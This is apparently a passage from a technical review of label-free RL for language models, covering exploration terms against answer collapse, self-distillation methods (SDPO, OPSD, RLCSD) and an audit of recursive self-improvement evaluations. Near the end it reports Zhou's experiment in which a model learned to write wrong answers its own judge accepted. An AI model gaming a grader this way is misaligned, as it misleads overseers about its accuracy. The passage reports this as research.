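Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding an exploration term, which encourages the model to keep giving varied answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, November 2026) calculates how strong this term must be, treating each problem separately. The reward pulls the model toward its leading answer, while the exploration term, of strength $c$, pulls it toward giving all $n$ possible answers equally often.

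An initial agreement reward scores each solution by the fraction of the other solutions that have the same answer. In the example with perfect squares, a solution with the answer 9 would get 9/15, or 0.6, and one with the answer 8 would get 3/15, or 0.2. The majority reward would instead give them 1 and 0, which increases the leading answer's advantage, so preventing collapse takes more exploration.

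For the agreement reward with a very large number of samples, the two forces balance when the leading answer has a probability of $M$ and

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten possible answers, the model always settles on one answer if $c$ is below 0.1 and always returns to equal probabilities if $c$ is above 0.278. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At $c = 0.2$, if the other answers are equally likely, a leading answer whose probability starts above 23.5% moves to 76.5%, while one that starts below 23.5% falls back to 10%. Exploration is therefore most effective early in training, before any answer has a large lead.

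With groups of 16 samples, the boundaries for the agreement reward fall to 0.0875 and 0.243, while those for the majority reward are three to four times as high, at 0.363 and 0.766. A setting that protects a model under one reward may therefore fail completely under the other.

This kind of exploration treats all answers alike, so in the model it can't change which answer is most common. In the example, it would keep some solutions with the answer 8, but 9 would still be more common. Correcting the majority answer requires other information, such as the result of a program that checks it.

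### From single letters to full solutions

Hwang and Hwang tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The model answered with a single letter, so they could calculate the exact probability of every answer. In four runs with the agreement reward, they started from a collapsed model and slowly increased the strength of the exploration term. The answers spread out again at the predicted strength of 0.243 or within one evaluation of that point. When they kept the strength constant during a run, the answers spread out at lower strengths than predicted.

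They also tested the majority reward with a bonus for rare answers. If $N$ of the $G$ solutions in a group share an answer, each of them receives a bonus of $-c_b\log(N/G)$. When all but one solution agree, the odd one out gets $c_b\log(G-1)$ more in bonus than the others but misses the majority reward of 1. It comes out ahead only if

$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

The bonus must be stronger if it is added after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, because that division enlarges the majority answer's advantage. With groups of 8 to 64 letters, every run that started from varied answers collapsed at 80% of the predicted strength, and none did at 118–125% of it.

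Each run is closer to a single observation than to 64 independent tests, because the answers to most of the 64 questions collapsed to the same letter, much as SRT's answers all became 1. The calculated boundaries for equal probabilities also require a fixed list of answers, which ordinary maths problems don't have. The bonus rule is easier to apply to such problems because it depends on the size of the group rather than the number of possible answers.

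Hwang and Hwang tested the rule on full solutions by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems in groups of eight. For a bonus added before the division, the predicted strength was 0.514 and the measured value was between 0.45 and 0.6. For a bonus added after the division, the predicted strength was 1.375 and the measured value was between 1.2 and 1.8. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the tracked problems collapsed to one answer within 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while the same bonus after the division made almost no difference.

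The effect on accuracy was mixed. In the second row of the table, a separate reward model picked one of 32 solutions to each problem.

| Measure | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Solution picked from 32 correct | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |
| At least one of 32 correct | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |

The bonus preserved more correct solutions but lost nearly all of the gain in single-solution accuracy. When the reward model could choose among 32 solutions, the untrained model did best. Hwang and Hwang chose problems so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong, which puts majority training at a disadvantage. The experiment supports the predicted thresholds for full solutions on one small Qwen model. However, the theory doesn't cover weights shared between problems, and larger models or longer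 training could behave differently.

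## Self-distillation from a model that sees the solution

On-policy self-distillation uses outside information, such as a reference solution or the error message from a failed program. Majority voting has no such information, so it reinforces a wrong answer whenever most of a model's solutions share the same mistake. In self-distillation, the model first attempts a problem without the information. A copy of the model, with the information in its prompt, then computes probabilities for each token of that attempt. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, much as in context distillation, but on the model's own attempts.

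Unlike Self-Rewarded Training, the method needs a verified solution or outside feedback, such as a set of tests for a program. It doesn't need human preference labels or a larger model as a teacher.

Two groups published versions of the method in January 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). Both groups wanted to improve on GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a long solution fails because of one mistake, GRPO discourages all of it, and if every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

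### One attempt under two prompts

In one example, Hübotter and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote a range that ended at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the copy's predictions differed from the attempt mainly at the end of the range.

The general loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)$$

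where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the model's attempt, $z$ the extra information and $\pi_T$ the copy. $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. Training treats the copy's probabilities as a fixed target. Without this rule, it could also lower the loss by making the copy ignore the extra information.

Suppose that after "n" the model gave a plus sign a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the copy gives them 20% and 80%. In its basic form, SDPO computes an advantage for each possible next token by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the copy's probability to the model's. The plus sign gets log(0.2/0.9), or −1.5, and the bracket gets log(0.8/0.1), or +2.1. DLMA adds up similar log-ratios over whole responses to get one score for a pair, whereas SDPO uses them to correct individual tokens.

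### How SDPO and OPSD differ

| | SDPO | OPSD |
|---|---|---|
| What the copy sees | A successful attempt by the model, if there is one, and error messages or failed tests | A reference solution from the dataset |
| Divergence | Reverse KL for code, Jensen-Shannon for science and tool use | Forward KL, with a cap on each token's contribution |
| Weights of the copy | A slow moving average of the model's weights | The starting model's weights |
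| Main tests | Code, science and tool use | Competition maths |

Reverse KL averages over the tokens that the model would write, so it mainly penalises those to which the copy gives low probability. Forward KL averages over the tokens that the copy favours and penalises the model for giving them too little probability. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far both distributions are from their average. The choice can matter a lot. In OPSD's tests on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, 50 steps with forward KL raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9%, while reverse KL reached 37.5% and Jensen-Shannon 36.9%.

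SDPO's results also depended on the copy's weights. When the copy used the model's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen copy and 49.3% with a moving average of the model's weights.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a direct mode. In OPSD, Zhao and colleagues had the model attempt each problem in direct mode while the copy ran in thinking mode. The copy therefore differed from the model both in seeing the reference solution and in using thinking mode, and the second difference turned out to be important.

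### The original results

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from 2025. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On four sciences and tool use, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO 67%, and SDPO's responses were less than a third as long. SDPO's advantage on code grew with model size, and with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that small models can't use feedback in a prompt well enough.

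The main claim for OPSD is efficiency. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. On three competition maths tests, OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 steps, while GRPO's best result was 37.7%. The larger models gained less. OPSD's final scores were 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and 63.4% for Qwen3-8B, slightly below GRPO's best of 62.7% and 64.0%. OPSD's best scores during training were 63.6% and 64.8%, slightly above GRPO's best. SFT on the same reference solutions lowered accuracy for all three models.

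### New coding problems

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues reran both methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026) and found a flaw in the coding comparison. SDPO's developers had trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems, using a random half of each problem's tests in training and the full set in the final evaluation. All the tests for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes half of them will usually pass the rest. A model could therefore score well by learning to solve these particular problems, without getting better at programming.

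Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. They ran each method four times on each of three models. The first three columns of results show accuracy after 80 steps, roughly when the original study compared the methods. The last column shows the change after 200 steps, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Training problems, tests used in training | Training problems, held-back tests | New problems | Change on new problems after 200 steps |
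|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 48.6% | 44.1% | 30.1% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 43.8% | 41.2% | 33.3% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | SDPO | 49.2% | 43.0% | 33.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | GRPO | 45.4% | 41.8% | 36.4% | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | SDPO | 52.9% | 48.5% | 25.2% | −9.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 39.7% | 36.2% | 32.7% | +2.6 |

For all three models, SDPO led on the training problems, even on the held-back tests, as its developers had reported, but GRPO led on new problems. After 200 steps, SDPO had raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the training problems by 23.1 points, but its accuracy on new problems had fallen.

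SDPO's early lead on the training problems was also temporary on the two Qwen models, where GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. Only Olmo still did better on these problems with SDPO at the end.

The drops on the Qwen models are too small to show that SDPO did harm. Each half contains about 65 problems, so a change of 2.5 points is less than two problems. The 9.9-point drop on Olmo is harder to dismiss, as is GRPO's lead on every model. The small training set may have made SDPO look worse than it would with more data. At the original rate of 32 problems per step, 200 steps go through each training problem about 100 times, which encourages memorisation. However, GRPO improved on new problems under the same conditions.

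Qwen3-14B also produced fewer distinct solutions per training problem with SDPO than with GRPO. SDPO's prompt may be one cause. When an attempt succeeds, the prompt gives the copy that same attempt as the correct solution, so the copy probably assigns a high probability to every token in it. Training then pushes the model to repeat that program, including choices that had nothing to do with its success.

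The flaw doesn't affect another use of SDPO, training on one hard problem in order to solve it. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a conversation that included the feedback. SDPO needed 1,739 attempts on average, about 20% fewer than the 2,180 for repeated sampling (counting failures as 2,750).

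### Accuracy in other domains

The original study trained and tested on different questions in science and tool use, so memorising solutions could not explain those gains. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B. SDPO again learned faster than GRPO in three of the four sciences, but after 200 steps the two methods had similar average accuracy in the training domains (66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO). SDPO was more accurate in chemistry (77.7% against 68.9%) and less accurate in tool use (53.5% against 66.3%).

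They then tested each model on the four domains it had not trained on. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain used for training | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Training on any science with SDPO substantially reduced performance elsewhere. Training on chemistry, for example, lowered accuracy in materials science from 59.0% to 36.0%, whereas GRPO raised it to 62.3%.

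Hübotter and colleagues had also looked for such losses, but only after training on code, and had found few. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may partly explain the difference. In the original settings, SDPO's learning rate for science was ten times both its rate for code and the rate in the standard GRPO runs. Some of the damage may therefore come from larger updates, and training at a lower rate would help show how much comes from the method itself.

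### What the reference solution adds in OPSD

If OPSD works because the copy has the solution, then removing the solution should remove most of the gain. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by training models with the correct solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem in the copy's prompt. They also ran the copy with thinking on and off. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the three maths tests. Before training, it was 63.1% in thinking mode and 19.3% in direct mode.

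| Solution in the copy's prompt | Copy's mode | Model tested in thinking mode | Model tested in direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Thinking | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| None | Thinking | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| For another problem | Thinking | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Correct | Direct | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| None | Direct | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| For another problem | Direct | 64.9% | 19.1% |

In thinking mode, which Zhao and colleagues used for their main results, every version gained between 1.4 and 2.2 points. Showing the copy the correct solution helped no more than showing it an irrelevant one or none. In direct mode, the gains were large if the copy had been thinking and close to zero if it hadn't. Removing the solution from the thinking copy's prompt made the gains even larger.

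In direct mode, Qwen3 models trained with a thinking copy often reasoned at length, stated an answer, wrote the marker that ends a block of thinking and then solved the problem again more neatly. Up to 69.9% of their responses contained this marker, although the models had never opened such a block. The responses were also about three to six times as long as before training. These patterns suggest that OPSD had largely taught the models to think in a mode meant for direct answers. The same Qwen3-8B model reaches 63.1% without training when the user turns thinking on.

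The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, is a partial exception. In thinking mode, it rose from 34.4% to 41.8% with the correct solution, 41.0% with another problem's solution and 39.7% with none. Having a solution in the prompt may have helped, but it didn't have to be the right one. Adhinarta and colleagues cite three other studies from around the same time that also attribute OPSD's gains to thinking mode.

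### Comparing the directions of the updates

Supporters of self-distillation have assumed that the copy of the model that sees the solution approximates an ideal teacher. The ideal teacher is the best policy from the derivation of DPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that, for a single problem, training towards the ideal teacher moves the model in exactly the direction that most increases its expected reward.

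They tested whether real copies come close to this ideal. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward on held-out problems, a small step of size $\eta$ in direction $g$ changes it by about

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla J(\theta),\, g \rangle$$

The reward therefore rises if the update and the gradient $\nabla J$ point in broadly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two directions match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The researchers estimated $\nabla J$ with GRPO on the held-out problems, then compared it with each method's update on the training problems.

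For code, GRPO's similarity was 0.121 on Qwen3-8B, 0.070 on Qwen3-14B and 0.422 on Olmo, while SDPO's was −0.167, 0.013 and 0.062. For maths, all 24 versions of OPSD on the Qwen models had negative similarity, while GRPO in direct mode had positive similarity on each of those models. The self-distillation updates were nearly identical from run to run, so random noise doesn't explain their poor direction.

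These figures describe only the first step of training, and they predict the final results poorly. OPSD with a thinking copy had a similarity of about −0.16 on Qwen3-8B, yet it raised accuracy in direct mode by at least 13.8 points. SDPO's similarity on Olmo was slightly positive, but accuracy on new problems fell by 9.9 points. The comparison may also favour GRPO, since GRPO supplied the reference direction. The comparison is good evidence that the copies are not ideal teachers, but the accuracy tests are better evidence of whether the methods work.

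### Style drift and the contrastive repair

A solution in the prompt changes the copy's writing style as well as what it rates as correct. A model that already has the answer has little need to hesitate or check its work, so it assigns higher probability to shorter, more confident text. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, call this effect privilege-induced style drift. On maths problems, they found that adding a correct solution to the prompt changed the log-probability of style tokens, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and paragraph breaks, by an average of 0.263, compared with 0.083 for task tokens, such as numbers and operators. Zhao and colleagues had noticed the same imbalance and introduced their cap on each token's contribution to limit it.

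RLCSD, published in June 2026, tries to cancel the style effect by using two hints, one correct and one wrong. Its signal for each token is

$$e_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, z_{\text{right}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, z_{\text{wrong}}, y_{<t})}$$

Both hints use the same template, which presents even the wrong solution as correct. Suppose "Therefore" has a probability of 10% without a hint and 30% with either hint. Ordinary self-distillation would reinforce it with a signal of log 3, or 1.1, but in RLCSD the effects of the two hints cancel and the signal is 0. A digit with a probability of 60% under the correct hint and 20% under the wrong one still gets a signal of 1.1. Wrong solutions vary widely, so RLCSD averages the probabilities over four of them. It also never uses an attempt as a hint when scoring that same attempt, because the copy would then be overconfident about every token.

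The contrast only adjusts a verified reward. A program checks the final answers, and GRPO turns the results into an advantage $A$ for each response. On the 20–30% of tokens where the contrast is strong enough, RLCSD changes this to

$$\tilde{A}_t = A + 0.5 \tanh\left(\frac{e_t}{1.3}\right)$$

If the adjustment would reverse the sign of the advantage, RLCSD sets the advantage to 0, so the copy can change how strongly each token counts but can't make training reward a wrong response. The digit's adjustment of +0.34 raises its advantage from +0.58 to +0.92 in a correct response and from −1.73 to −1.39 in a wrong one. In the wrong response, training therefore discourages the digit less than the tokens around it.

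### RLCSD's results

Pan and colleagues trained four reasoning models on maths and on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The maths scores are averages over AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The training puzzles had four to eight characters, and the test puzzles had up to eleven.

| Model | Task | Before training | GRPO | OPSD | SDPO | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
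| Qwen3-1.7B | Maths | 51.9% | 55.1% | 52.6% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Logic | 47.6% | 53.1% | 50.3% | 52.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 75.5% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Logic | 60.1% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Maths | 76.6% | 78.6% | 77.3% | 76.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Logic | 59.6% | 66.0% | 59.0% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Maths | 77.3% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
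| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Logic | 56.2% | 61.2% | 60.7% | 61.6% | 66.1% |

RLCSD had the highest average in every row. Its lead over GRPO in maths was at most 1.4 points, and the three maths tests contain only 100 problems in total. The logic results are stronger, because RLCSD beat GRPO by 2 to 9 points in all 12 comparisons on puzzles with nine, ten and eleven characters, which were larger than any in training. A model can't do this by memorising training problems. In maths, responses became shorter with every self-distillation method in the comparison except RLCSD.

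As in the October study, neither OPSD nor SDPO consistently beat GRPO. However, these tests did not exactly repeat the original experiments. Pan and colleagues kept thinking mode on throughout, while both original studies had their models answer directly during training.

Further tests on Qwen3-4B show how much each part of RLCSD contributed. With only the correct hint, RLCSD scored 74.8% in maths and 61.5% in logic, compared with 78.4% and 68.2% for the full method. When the contrast replaced the verified reward instead of adjusting it, the scores were 75.7% and 62.4%, both below GRPO's. The contrast therefore seems useful for refining a reward but too unreliable to replace one. Adding the contrast to OPSD brought smaller gains, of 1.0 point in maths and 0.9 in logic.

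The two hints may still differ in style, because in these experiments the correct solution came from the dataset and the wrong ones were the model's own failed attempts. Any consistent difference between these sources remains in the signal, just as differences unrelated to quality remain in delta learning's pairs. RLCSD can also use the model's own correct attempts as hints, which would make the two hints more alike.

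RLCSD skips any problem without both right and wrong attempts, so it also loses SDPO's advantage of being able to learn from error messages before the first correct attempt.

Adhinarta and colleagues excluded RLCSD and similar methods from their study because these methods keep GRPO's reward and use the copy only to adjust it. The study's negative results therefore don't apply to RLCSD, and the researchers mention contrastive methods among those that might overcome the problems they found.

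## How well published evaluations test self-improvement claims

SDPO's lead over GRPO in programming disappeared when Adhinarta and colleagues tested both methods on new problems. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how often studies of recursive self-improvement include such tests. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system uses its own outputs, judgements or experience to improve itself, and the improved system then carries out the next round. Self-Rewarding Language Models is an example from preference training.

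### The sample and the coding

On 17 October 2026, the researchers searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, more than half of them posted since the start of September. They left out surveys, position papers, pure theory and anything else that didn't run and evaluate an improvement loop. Of the remaining 114 studies, 90 describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, and the other 24 mention it only as motivation.

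An AI assistant filled in 30 items about each study's claims and evidence. To check this work, a person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had given which answer, and sided with the person in 174 of them. Chen and colleagues clarified their rules and had the assistant redo the affected items, but no person checked most of the new answers. The sample suggests that the assistant still too often marked studies as having independent tests.

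### Five claims and their evidence

The audit separates five claims that such studies make. The last column of the table shows how many of the 90 studies reported the main evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The final model is better | A comparison with the starting model on tasks unused for training or selection, by a grader that doesn't share the training judge's errors | 54 of 90 (60%), counting only the tasks |
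| Gains accumulate | The same independent test across rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| Gains repeat | Two or more new runs of the whole loop, each tested independently | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improvement procedure gets better | An earlier and a later procedure applied to the same starting system with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |
| Improvements compound | Repeated comparisons of that kind, with a growing advantage for the later procedure | Not measured |

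Under a looser standard, 81 of the 90 studies tested their final system on tasks beyond those used to develop it. But 14 of these also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version of the model to report. Another 5 kept only some of the tasks separate, and 8 didn't report whether they kept them separate.

The figures are lower in the human-coded sample. Of its 22 studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement, ten (45%) used independent tasks and three (14%) tested two or more reruns. These counts are small, so the exact shares are uncertain, but here too reruns were rarer than independent tests.

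Selecting changes by their scores on the test tasks can produce gains from noise alone. Suppose a loop proposes 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the loop will accept about four changes, and the score will rise by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the errors. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the score rises 5 points with no real improvement. But similar versions of a model tend to make similar errors on the same tasks, which reduces the effect. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were not real improvements. A stricter rule, which accounts for repeated use of the same tasks, accepted none of these false improvements and gave almost the same final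 performance.

The evidence fell furthest short of what was needed for claims about the improvement procedure. Of the 26 studies that made such a claim, 23 included a related comparison, and the new procedure did better in 22 of those. But most comparisons didn't start both procedures from the same system. Suppose either procedure would add 10 points to system A and 80 points to system B. If researchers apply the old procedure to A and the new one to B, the new one will seem far better, even though the two are equally good.

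Seven studies avoided this problem by starting both procedures from the same system, and four of them also gave both the same budget. One of these four, MetaRSI, applied the original procedure to one copy of a system and the updated procedure to another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. A similar test for Self-Rewarding Language Models would have an early and a late judge label the same responses, train a copy of the same model on each judge's labels, and compare the results.

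### When graders share the same errors

New test tasks are not enough if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge used in training. Chen and colleagues treat the training judge's score as the sum of true quality, a systematic bias $b$ and random noise. The grader used in the final test has its own noise and a share $\lambda$ of the same bias. The measured gain then differs from the true gain, on average, by

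$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}\right]$$

Suppose training makes a model's answers more convincing but no more correct, and this raises the judge's score by 10 points. A grader with $\lambda = 0$ will report no gain, one with $\lambda = 0.6$ a gain of 6 points, and the original judge, with $\lambda = 1$, a gain of 10. More test tasks won't remove this error. It could arise if both graders prefer long answers or text like the judge's own.

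The formula assumes that biases add up, and it doesn't give the size of $\lambda$ for any real pair of graders. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ only by comparing the graders with a reference that doesn't share the bias, such as a program that checks answers or reliable labels.

### A judge that accepted more wrong answers

Chen and colleagues illustrate the argument with an experiment from outside their sample. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems from GSM8K and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. The model wrote four answers to each training problem, and Zhou used DPO to train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou also checked the final answers against the known solutions, but only to measure accuracy.

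Training raised the share of test answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that its judge would accept. In a control experiment, Zhou chose the preferred answers by checking them against the solutions. The judge's scores then didn't diverge from accuracy, which rose by 3 points. This suggests that the judge's labels, not DPO, caused the problem.

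Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. In one run, the share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma 3 12B. Zhou also tried accepting an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all approved it. Over three runs, this panel accepted an average of 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards.

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer in a fixed format without its usual reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, so there is less room for a gap between the two when a model is usually right. In a single run that allowed reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only 9 points. The risk of a large gap is therefore greatest on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

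The effect also varied between runs. When Gemma 3 12B served as both model and judge, its acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, without a significant change in accuracy. It didn't rise in the other two, so a single run could have led to either conclusion.

When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 72% when Zhou only instructed it to solve the problem independently. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, the same rule made the smallest judge less reliable. Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This stopped the judge from accepting more wrong answers, but accuracy still didn't improve.

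### How much several judges add

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Five small open models, each used with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21, so these ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time on one benchmark, far more often than that of the small models. Strong judges may therefore be the better choice, but agreement among them adds less confidence than it seems to.

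*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related problem when a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own. The judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake. This overestimate tends to be larger for models from the judge's own provider.

A study in the audit's sample shows how results can depend on the grader. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had several copies of Qwen3.6-27B work together on research tasks. The model compared the results in pairs, and the researchers trained it on the attempts it ranked highest. Over two rounds, its win rate against the original model on three new tasks rose from 53.9% to 69.9%, according to outside judges, one of which had also generated the tasks. On two benchmarks where programs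 check the work, scores fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. The judges may have overestimated the improvement, but these benchmarks also test different skills from the research tasks.

### What the audit can say about preference training

The audit's percentages don't apply directly to preference training. Its sample includes agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and memory, and the counts don't separate these from models that learn from preference pairs. The search also missed methods whose developers don't use the term "recursive self-improvement", such as RLCD and delta learning. Developers who train a model once might claim only that the final model is better, and that claim needs no evidence about later rounds.

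Chen and colleagues also coded 20 well-known works on self-improvement, nearly all from outside their search. Three are closely related to preference training: *Self-Rewarding Language Models*; Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also judges its own judgements; and SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written responses to its own. All three studies tested their models across rounds, but none reported independently tested reruns, a control with uninformative feedback or a baseline with a fully matched budget but no self-improvement loop. These codes record only what the researchers published, so a missing test doesn't mean that the method would have failed it.

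### Questions to ask about a new method

- Did the researchers use the test tasks to choose a checkpoint, a setting or a filter for the training data? If so, the result needs confirmation on other tasks.
- Who graded the test, and how often does that grader agree with a reliable reference on answers written after training? Agreement measured before training can be misleading, because training may produce exactly the errors that the grader misses.
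- Did the starting model get a fair test? Chandak and colleagues list answer formats, the extraction of final answers, sampling temperature and output limits among the reasons for understated starting scores. Fixing these takes no training.
- What happens with random or otherwise uninformative labels? If they produce a similar gain, the labels probably weren't responsible. Only 17 of the 90 studies included a control of this kind.
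- What else could the same budget have bought? Depending on the method, the fair comparison may be SFT on the chosen responses or picking the best of several answers. In the audit, 33 of the 90 studies matched the budgets.
- How many times did the researchers run the whole method, and how much did the results vary? Testing one trained model repeatedly doesn't answer this. Two successful runs show that a gain can recur, but not how reliably.
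- If the method runs for several rounds, did independent test scores rise along with the training scores? A claim that the judge or the procedure itself improved also needs a comparison from the same starting model.
- Do the tests cover everything that the title and abstract promise? In the human-coded sample, 55% of the studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement presented a broader scope than they had tested.
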